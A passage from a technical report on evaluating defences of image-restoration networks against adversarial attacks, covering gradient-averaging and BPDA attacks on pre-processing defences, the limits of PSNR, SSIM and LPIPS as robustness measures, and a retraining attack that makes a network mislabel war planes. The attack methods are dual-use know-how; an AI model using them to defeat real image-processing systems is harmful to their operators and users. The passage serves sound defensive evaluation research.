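$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla L_i(R_i x'),\qquad L_i(z)=\lVert f(z)-f(R_i x)\rVert_2 .$$

The attacker does not need to guess which resize the system will use, because averaging over the possible resizes gives more weight to patterns that survive most of them.

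This method defeated the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried had left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed averaging over many more resizing and padding choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did this averaging and reduced the accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of 8. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

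### Why many adaptive tests still fail

By 2020, almost every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke or seriously weakened all thirteen defences they examined. They did this with existing methods, using simpler attacks adapted more carefully to each defence.

One of the thirteen defences resembles the frequency masks for super-resolution. It kept only the strongest coefficients of an image's cosine transform and turned them back into an image for a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers tested it only on images attacked beforehand, and reported over 75% accuracy when the attacker changed 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the transform and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for a classifier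 with no defence.

The next table shows two randomised defences for CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 8. One mixes the input with other images and averages the results. The other, ME-Net, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest.

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' adaptive attack | Accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack | Accuracy without the pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
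| Mixing with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | about 10% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | over 40% (adversarial training alone) |

The original evaluation of the mixing defence averaged finished perturbations, each from an attack that had already failed. Averaging the gradients at every step of the attack worked much better. For ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients across 40 random masks per step. The last row shows that adding ME-Net to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

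Tramèr and colleagues recommend including any pre-processing in the attack wherever possible. They treat a test with an unaware attacker as only a sanity check. It is suspicious if an adaptive attack does hardly more damage than this check, because knowing the defence should normally help the attacker.

More recent work has found similar problems in defences that clean images with large networks. *TARO* (2026) includes a case study of a defence that adjusts each image in an inner loop. The original test lost part of the gradient in that loop, so the attacker could not account for how changing the input would change the cleaning, and the defence looked stronger than it was. Limited memory can also prevent a full test, because computing the full gradient through a diffusion network normally requires storing every intermediate step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for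 Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute the exact gradient with memory use that does not grow with the number of steps.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. *AMRM-Pure* cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences, and projected gradient descent with averaged gradients gave a more reliable result. This is a reason to give more weight to PuriFlow's small gain under averaged gradients than to its large gains under AutoAttack.

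Some defences survive such tests. *Keep It Real* compares compression networks placed in front of classifiers. One, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but failed when the attacker trained another network to imitate it and used that network's gradients instead. With another, CRDR, the classifiers kept most of their accuracy under both kinds of attack. Attacks that used CRDR's own gradients were generally the strongest or close to it, which suggests that its robustness did not come from hiding those gradients.

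### What the published tests of restoration defences measured

The table shows what the three main papers on restoration defences report about their attacks.

| | One-pixel resize (2019) | Random masks and detector (2021) | QHNet (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | EDSR, not the resize | described as all parameters of the target network | the weather-removal network, not QHNet |
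| What the gradient passed through | EDSR | not stated for the masks or detector | the weather-removal network |
| Number of steps | 50 | 10 (2 in training) | 1, 5 or 10 |
| Treatment of randomness | none needed, as the resize is fixed | not stated | none needed, as QHNet has no random step |

#### One-pixel resize

Choi and colleagues called the resize a simple defence and left more advanced ones to later work. They did not claim that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

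#### Random masks and detector

Yue and colleagues note that gradients can pass through their masks, which makes a proper adaptive attack possible, but they do not say whether they averaged the gradients over the random masks. If the attacker drew only one set of masks at each of the ten steps, the gradients may have been too noisy to do full damage. Ten steps are also few, since the damage grew substantially with more steps in Dai and Jiang's tests.

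An attacker who knows about the masks can choose patterns that the mask on the input always lets through. The masks' frequency threshold is never below 0.43, so about 29% of all coefficients in a square image always pass. Stripes of +8, +8, −8, −8, for example, have a frequency of about 0.35 and pass through the input mask almost unchanged. Averaging the gradients would favour such patterns, although the masks inside the network may still weaken the errors they cause.

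The detector offers another way in, since an attacked image that it classifies as clean skips the masks. An attacker could look for a perturbation that maximises

$$\lVert f(x+d)-f(x)\rVert_2-\lambda\,p(x+d),$$

where $f$ is the network without masks, $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. This would probably do less damage than an attack that ignored the detector, but how much less is unknown. Yue and colleagues trained the detector on ordinary attacks and then froze it, and they state that they did not attack it during adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues fooled several detectors for classifiers with losses of this kind.

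The adversarial training used only two steps per image. Given the ME-Net result, the combined system needs to be tested against a stronger attack, because part of its high robustness score may depend on the attack being weak.

#### QHNet

Frants and Again call their tests white-box because the attacker knew everything about the weather-removal network, but the tests are grey-box as this report uses the term. They leave what they call grey-box attacks to future work.

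The QHNet paper also argues that the network prevents gradient-based attacks because its thresholding is not differentiable, but the formula does not support this. With the paper's fitted values, the output jumps only where a coefficient's magnitude is exactly 1. The slope is between 0.71 and 0.79 below that threshold and 0.999 above it, so standard software would compute a usable gradient and miss only the effect of the jumps. Even bit-depth reduction, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere, did not protect classifiers.

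The attacker could also use the smooth curve that Frants and Agaian substituted for the sharp threshold when training QHNet. An attacker could run the real QHNet to compute the output and use the smooth version to compute the gradient, which is exactly BPDA. Athalye and colleagues used a similar smooth replacement against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. That defence had kept 50% accuracy under its developers' own attack at a budget of 8, but BPDA reduced this to zero.

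Like other trained cleaning networks, QHNet could even do harm under an adaptive attack. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) measured this effect for a cleaning network in front of a classifier. When the attacker targeted both together, the attacked images differed from the originals by 7.51 on average before cleaning and 18.68 after, so the cleaner made the perturbation about two and a half times larger.

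### When protection against unaware attackers is useful

Grey-box protection still has some value, because attackers prepare many perturbations without access to the system that will process the picture. For example, an attacker may compute a universal perturbation on a public copy of EDSR and add it to thousands of pictures. Those pictures will do less harm at a photo service that resizes its inputs before running EDSR. The 2019 test is reasonable evidence for this situation.

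Some developers present pre-processing as only part of a defence. *Shield* (2018), which protects classifiers with JPEG compression, describes its method as one layer among several and not as a complete answer to future attacks. Resizing, which takes little compute, could play the same role in front of an adversarially trained network, but the combination would need testing.

The protection depends on attackers not adapting, but adapting to a resize is easy. There are only a few common interpolation methods, so an attacker who merely suspects a resize can average the gradient over all of them, and over some blurs and JPEG settings. Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and submit images to the system. The tester can keep random choices secret, as long as the attacker knows how the system makes them.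 A grey-box result is therefore useful for estimating the harm from ready-made perturbations, but an operator who expects attacks designed for their service should not rely on it.

### What an adequate test would report

An adequate report would begin by listing what the attacker knows about the restoration network, the defence and its settings, and any random choices, since researchers use "white-box" and "grey-box" in different ways. *PurSAMERE* (2026), on a defence for classifiers, is a good example. It separates a 20-step attack on the classifier alone from adaptive attacks with 20 and 200 steps, in which the attacker knows even the seed that determines the random numbers. Another version of the attack averages the gradient over a stated number of independent runs.

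The main attack should use the gradient of the whole system, computed exactly for a resize and with an approximation described in the report for JPEG or QHNet. The number of steps should increase until the damage stops growing. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps and consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand. For I-FGSM, the researchers should also try step sizes larger than $\varepsilon/T$.

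Testing a defence with several different attacks is more reliable than testing it with one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attacks can invalidate claims of robustness, and describes AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding the most damaging attack implementations. Athalye and colleagues advise keeping the most harmful result for each image and then averaging over images. For restoration, this means taking the lowest PSNR that any of the attacks produces on each image and averaging those values. The result can be much lower than the average under any single attack.

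A random defence makes a restoration network's output vary even without an attack, so researchers should compare $f(R_i(x+d))$ with $f(R_i x)$ for the same random resize $R_i$. Otherwise, the normal variation will count as damage. They should also use new random choices for the final measurement, because a perturbation may work only for the choices used to compute it. If users can submit a picture repeatedly, the worst of several runs matters as well as the average. Tramèr and colleagues found that one classifier with a random defence mislabelled 5% to 10% of unattacked images by chance on any given run, so an attacker could keep submitting an image until it was mislabelled.

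The report should also include the grey-box result, results from an attack that doesn't use gradients, and results at several budgets, to show whether the defence is hiding gradients from the attacker. Other researchers need the code and all settings to check the claim. For the one-pixel resize, a testable claim would name the interpolation method and give EDSR's lowest average PSNR on BSD100 at a budget of 8 against an attacker who knows about the resize.

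## Do higher image-quality scores mean greater robustness?

Higher image-quality scores do not mean greater robustness. PSNR and SSIM measure how similar two images are, and whether a score is relevant to robustness depends on which two images are compared. In a November 2026 test of face restoration, two networks had the same PSNR on unattacked pictures, but one amplified small input changes 27 times as strongly as the other. For networks designed to produce realistic texture, better scores can even accompany lower robustness.

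### Which two images to compare

Testing a defended network involves three comparisons. The table lists them, with the results for a useless network that returns a flat grey image (every pixel at 128) for any input. These results assume photographs whose pixel values typically differ from 128 by 60 levels.

| Images compared | What the comparison measures | Grey network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked output with clean output | stability | identical images, infinite PSNR |
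| Attacked output with ground truth | usefulness under attack | 12.6 dB |
| Unattacked output with ground truth, with and without the defence | clean cost | 12.6 dB, compared with 27 to 28 dB for a good super-resolution network |

No real network can be more stable than one that outputs the same grey image for every input. An attack can't change that output, so it lowers the network's score against the ground truth by 0 dB. Only the fact that this score is low to begin with shows that the network is worthless.

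Conversely, an attack can change an output a lot without making it look bad. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* points out that the attacked output may still be a natural picture that could have produced the same degraded input. The stability score is then low even though a viewer sees nothing wrong. The change may not matter in a holiday photo, but it does if someone wants to identify a face.

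The three comparisons limit one another. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square difference between the attacked and clean outputs, $c$ the error of the clean output against the ground truth, and $a$ the error of the attacked output against the ground truth. Then

$$|s-c|\le a\le s+c .$$

For EDSR on Set5, $s$ was about 36 levels and $c$ about 6, so the attacked output was between 30 and 42 levels from the ground truth. A stability score is a much weaker guide to this distance when the two errors are similar in size. With $s=14$, as for EDSR behind the one-pixel resize, and $c=11$, the distance could be anywhere from 3 to 25 levels. The lower end is unlikely, because the attack would have to correct most of the network's ordinary mistakes. If the two errors were unrelated, the distance would be about 18 levels.

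### Equal quality, unequal stability

*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* gives the clearest evidence that image quality without an attack does not predict stability. The next table shows results for 3,000 faces. LPIPS, the trained measure of visible difference, compares images by a network's internal features (lower is better). The gain is the output change divided by the input change, measured here under a query-only attack with a typical change of at most 2.5 levels.

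| Network | PSNR, clean output with ground truth | LPIPS, clean output with ground truth | Mean gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMRF | 25.82 dB | 0.367 | 0.47 | 2.91 |
| ELIR | 25.82 dB | 0.374 | 12.82 | 36.00 |
| DiffBIR | 25.42 dB | 0.387 | 0.90 | 10.28 |
| LipsFlower (BayesFlow version) | 23.41 dB | 0.508 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| OSDFace | 23.38 dB | 0.364 | 4.99 | 8.13 |

PMRF and ELIR have almost the same scores on both quality measures but differ enormously in gain. The two networks at the bottom have nearly the same PSNR, and the one with the much worse LPIPS is more stable.

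The problem lies more in the choice of reference image than in the scores themselves. PMRF and ELIR had nearly the same LPIPS when the researchers compared their outputs with the ground truth. When the researchers instead compared each network's attacked output with its clean output, PMRF scored 0.009 and ELIR 0.459.

### The vulnerability index

Choi and colleagues introduced the vulnerability index (input PSNR divided by output PSNR) because attacks with the same budget change some inputs much more than others.

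The index divides one PSNR by another, but decibels already express ratios. A 10 dB fall always means that the root-mean-square error has grown by a factor of about 3.2, yet the index is 1.5 when PSNR falls from 30 to 20 dB and 1.25 when it falls from 50 to 40 dB. Subtracting the PSNRs avoids this problem, because the difference depends only on how much the error grew.

This can reverse a ranking. The last two rows below use Huang and colleagues' results for fourfold enlargement with a budget of 8.

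| Case | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Vulnerability index | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 30 dB | 20 dB | 1.50 | 3.2 times |
| Example 2 | 50 dB | 40 dB | 1.25 | 3.2 times |
| LIIF | 38.36 dB | 16.62 dB | 2.31 | 12.2 times |
| CiaoSR | 32.80 dB | 12.35 dB | 2.66 | 10.5 times |

CiaoSR is more vulnerable than LIIF according to the index. But the attack also changed CiaoSR's input more, and LIIF amplified the change to its input more strongly. The index mixes amplification with the absolute quality of the output, so a small difference in the index between two networks means little.

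This criticism does not undermine the main conclusions of the 2021 study. An index above 1 still means that the error grew, so the findings that DnCNN stayed near 1 and that no defence brought the vulnerable networks back to 1 hold. Comparisons of several defences on one network are also valid if the attacked input is the same each time, because the index then ranks the defences exactly as output PSNR would. However, the index does not measure usefulness, since the grey network would have an index of 0.

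### What changes with SSIM

Choi and colleagues repeated their comparison with SSIM in place of PSNR. The overall pattern was similar, but the image-translation networks looked more vulnerable than the super-resolution networks by PSNR and less vulnerable by SSIM.

The researchers explain that attacks on translation networks caused larger pixel changes but tended to alter the content or texture of the picture. Attacks on super-resolution networks caused smaller changes that looked like noise, which people find more annoying. The researchers' 2020 study of super-resolution alone found similar tendencies with both scores, so the choice of score seems to matter most when comparing networks that do different jobs.

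It can matter within super-resolution too, as two of the networks that Dai and Jiang attacked through their guide pictures show.

| Network | PSNR under attack | Loss of PSNR | SSIM under attack | Loss of SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 21.84 dB | 3.56 dB | 0.560 | 0.200 |
| MASA | 19.69 dB | 4.96 dB | 0.581 | 0.145 |

TTSR is more robust than MASA by PSNR but less robust by SSIM, so a paper that reported only one of these scores could have ranked either network first. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the attack shifted brightness more in MASA's outputs and disturbed fine structure more in TTSR's.

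### Small changes that matter

PSNR and SSIM average over the whole picture, so they can miss a small change that alters its meaning. In 2019, Choi and colleagues showed people images altered by the targeted attacks described earlier. All 20 observers read the number on the score card as 89 instead of 87, and 10 of 20 saw closed eyes in the video frame of a man whose eyes were open. Both attacks had a budget of 16.

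These demonstrations use two pictures, and the paper reports no matching test of how people judged the clean outputs. The result for the image-quality score is much firmer than the result for human observers, since a sample of only 20 is compatible with anything from about 27% to 73% of people being misled.

A calculation shows how little such a change can affect the scores. Suppose an output has 480 by 320 pixels, and turning a 7 into a 9 requires changing 100 of them by 150 levels. The mean squared error is then

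$$\frac{100\times150^2}{480\times320}\approx14.6,$$

which gives a PSNR of 36.5 dB. That is well above the 30 dB at which Choi and colleagues treat two images as visually identical, a threshold they took from a paper on image encryption. SSIM fares no better. If the digit fits into a square of 20 by 20 pixels and each SSIM window covers 11 by 11, the change touches about 0.6% of the windows. Even if their scores fell to zero, the average would fall by only 0.006.

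Measuring quality only in the region that matters solves this. Within the 20-by-20 square, the same change gives a PSNR of 10.6 dB. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) uses this approach for radio-wave imaging. For one of its attacks, which replaces one object with another, it computes PSNR and SSIM only over the region that contains the object. It also compares attacked images with both the clean image and the attacker's target. If an attacked image is closer to the target, the attacker has largely succeeded, whatever the average quality. However, a regional score requires the tester to know in advance which region matters.

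### An index based on gradients

A score measured under one attack may be high only because the attack was weak. In 2019, Choi and colleagues therefore adapted CLEVER, a measure of classifier robustness that does not depend on a particular attack. Their version is the largest sum of absolute gradients introduced earlier, over 1,024 random perturbations $\Delta^{(i)}$ of an image $x$ within a budget of 1:

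$$B=\max_{i=1,\dots,1024}\ \sum_j\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\big(x+\Delta^{(i)}\big)\right| .$$

$B$ is called a robustness index, although a higher value means greater vulnerability. If $B$ were the true maximum over all perturbations within the budget $\varepsilon$, it would guarantee that no attack within that budget could move the output further than $\varepsilon B$ from the clean output.

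But 1,024 random samples cannot establish the true maximum. For example, a network might take a single input value between −1 and 1. Its output changes at a rate of 1 almost everywhere, but in one interval 0.0001 wide the rate is 10,000, so the output jumps by 1. There is only about a 5% chance that any of the samples falls in this interval. If none does, the index is 1. A real image has tens of thousands of input values, so random samples cover a far smaller share of the possible inputs. The original CLEVER uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how large the unseen maximum might be. The 2019 version takes the largest sampled value.

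The index can also be badly misleading for defended networks. Bit-depth reduction hides the gradient, so a network behind it would normally have an index of 0, the best possible value.

For undefended super-resolution networks, Choi and colleagues describe the index as strongly correlated with PSNR under I-FGSM but give no coefficient. ESRGAN had the highest index values and the lowest PSNR, while CARN and the smaller version of EDSR were similar on both measures. The pattern was the same at budgets of 1, 2 and 4. In their 2020 study, entropy regularisation improved both measures for EDSR.

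The index is useful as a cross-check, although this agreement is not fully independent evidence because I-FGSM follows the gradient of the same loss. The index does not save computation, since it needs 1,024 gradients per image, about 20 times as many as a 50-step attack.

The gains in the face restoration test are also only lower bounds on the possible amplification. An upper bound requires a proof, which is possible for bicubic interpolation because its weights are fixed.

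### Why better realism can mean lower robustness

Realism conflicts with fidelity, meaning low error against the ground truth, as described earlier. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* proves that it also conflicts with stability. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which a network can increase the distance between two inputs. Let $W$ measure how far pairs of restored and degraded images are, statistically, from pairs of real and degraded images. If the degradation loses information and the network always gives the same output for the same input, then

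$$K\ge\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2 ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants. A small $W$ means that the outputs look natural and also fit the inputs. Reducing $W$ to a hundredth makes the first term ten times larger, and as $W$ approaches zero, $K$ has to grow without limit. Without values for the constants, though, the theorem predicts a trend and not the sensitivity of any particular network. A large $K$ could also come from one unusual input.

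The researchers therefore measured the average gain of 14 super-resolution networks under I-FGSM with a budget of 1. They replaced $W$ with a version of FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Networks with better realism by this measure tended to have higher gains. The main plots leave out networks that lie far from this trend, so it looks cleaner than it is.

The attack on GFPGAN described earlier shows how the instability can affect a later decision. Across 1,000 faces, the share that a second gender classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. RRDB, a blurrier network that the researchers trained on the same data for pixel accuracy alone, was safer in this test, with the share falling from 59.1% to 56.9%.

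The theorem does not cover networks that draw a different random output each time.

### Attacks on the quality metrics

LPIPS was meant to match human judgement better than a comparison of raw pixels, but *R-LPIPS* (2023) explains that metrics based on a trained network's features also inherit the network's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small to see often reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to a reference, while people's opinion stays the same. Metrics that need no reference image are also vulnerable. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova et al., 2023) tested 15 of them and found all susceptible, though some much less than others.

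More recent metrics have not solved the problem. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) tested LPIPS, the newer metric TOPIQ and its own metric, also called BiRQA, on KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted images with human ratings. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with those ratings, which is 1 if the metric ranks the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The attack was AutoAttack with a budget of 8.

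| Metric | No attack | Attack | After robust training, no attack | After robust training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 | 0.860 | 0.532 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.269 | 0.911 | 0.576 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.350 | 0.941 | 0.597 |

Robust training is harder for a quality metric than for a classifier. A perturbed picture of a zebra still shows a zebra, but its quality may have dropped slightly, so its old rating may no longer be exactly right. Gushchin and colleagues attack half of each training batch and require only that an attacked image's score stay between the scores of the unattacked images with the next lower and next higher human ratings. This roughly doubled the correlation under attack for LPIPS and TOPIQ, but all three metrics still lost more than a third of their normal correlation.

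Someone who attacks a restoration network does not usually attack the metric as well, so LPIPS remains informative in an ordinary robustness test. Scores are more likely to mislead when developers train a restoration network to improve the metric, because training then rewards any output that scores well, including output with flaws the metric misses. Gushchin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such training lowered real image quality or caused visible artefacts. They also warn that developers could exploit weak metrics to inflate their results in public benchmarks.

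Reporting several unrelated metrics reduces the risk. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine metrics, including PSNR, LPIPS and FID, to judge whether perturbations are visible, because individual metrics can disagree on attacked images. It notes that FID is sensitive to pre-processing and unreliable for small sets of images.

### Normal scores from a malicious network

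AdvSR, the retraining attack by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues described earlier, shows that even good scores against the ground truth do not make a network trustworthy. The attacker minimises the loss

$$L=L_{\text{classifier}}+\lambda L_{\text{restoration}} .$$

The first term rewards outputs that a classifier labels correctly, except that the attacker has relabelled every war plane in the training data as a tractor trailer. The second term keeps the output close to the ground truth, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The table compares normally trained networks with altered ones when the classifier has five categories.

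| Network | PSNR, normal → altered | SSIM | LPIPS | War planes labelled as tractor trailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 26.59 → 25.99 dB | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 4% → 82% |
| EDSR | 27.50 → 26.31 dB | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 4% → 68% |
| SwinIR | 27.34 → 27.59 dB | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 4% → 80% |

The altered SwinIR had a slightly higher PSNR than the normal one. The classifier's accuracy on the other four categories stayed at 97% or more, so its overall accuracy would not have raised much suspicion either. The percentages in the last column come from only 50 pictures of war planes, and the researchers tested one pair of categories and one type of classifier.

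SRCNN and EDSR lost some quality, most clearly in LPIPS. But someone who downloads a network rarely has an unaltered copy to compare it with, and a PSNR of 26 dB looks unremarkable by itself. With 20 categories, the alteration was much easier to notice because PSNR fell by 2.7 to 6.5 dB. This may no longer be true, since Reid and colleagues reported in September 2026 that they had refined the attack to work with more categories and be less visible.

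Their detector uses information that PSNR and SSIM lose by averaging. It measures the strength of an output's patterns in 256 bands, from coarse to fine. Altered versions of EDSR and SwinIR produced much stronger patterns in the finest bands, whereas altered SRCNN produced weaker ones in most of them. After training on all three types of network, the detector correctly classified 93% of outputs overall and 86% of SRCNN's.

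A stability test would not reveal AdvSR, because the attack needs no perturbation. A network's output could change very little under small input changes and still be misclassified every time.

### Choosing a measure

If software will process the restored image, the software's accuracy is the most direct test. Huang and colleagues measured text recognition accuracy at 54.25% on small images, 55.15% after super-resolution, and 25.02% when the small images contained a perturbation. Super-resolution raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and the perturbation then lowered it by 30, which is easier to interpret than a loss in decibels. Overall accuracy is not enough, however, because in the AdvSR test only the accuracy for war planes revealed the problem.

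Averages over many images should be reported with a worst-case figure. DiffBIR's mean gain was below 1, but its mean over the worst 5% of images was 2.89. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. LipsFlower improved the BayesFlow network's worst case but made its average slightly worse, which is an improvement only if one very bad result matters more than many slightly worse ones.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
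|---|---|---|
| How much can an attack change the output? | attacked output compared with clean output, or the gain | whether either output is any good |
| Is the output still accurate under attack? | attacked output compared with ground truth | small changes that alter the meaning |
| What does a defence cost in normal use? | unattacked output compared with ground truth, with and without the defence | any effect of an attack |
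| Can an attacker change a number or a face? | score for the affected region, similarity to the attacker's target, human observers | changes in places nobody checked |
| Does later software still work? | its accuracy, separately for each category | damage that this software ignores but people notice |
| How bad can a single result be? | lowest score, mean of the worst 5% | stronger attacks that nobody tried |
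| Is there a limit that no attack can exceed? | a mathematical bound on amplification | whether the output is useful |

For a number-plate reader, accuracy and the worst results matter most. A photo service that receives few attacks would care more about how much the defence degrades unattacked images, since every customer's pictures pass through it.
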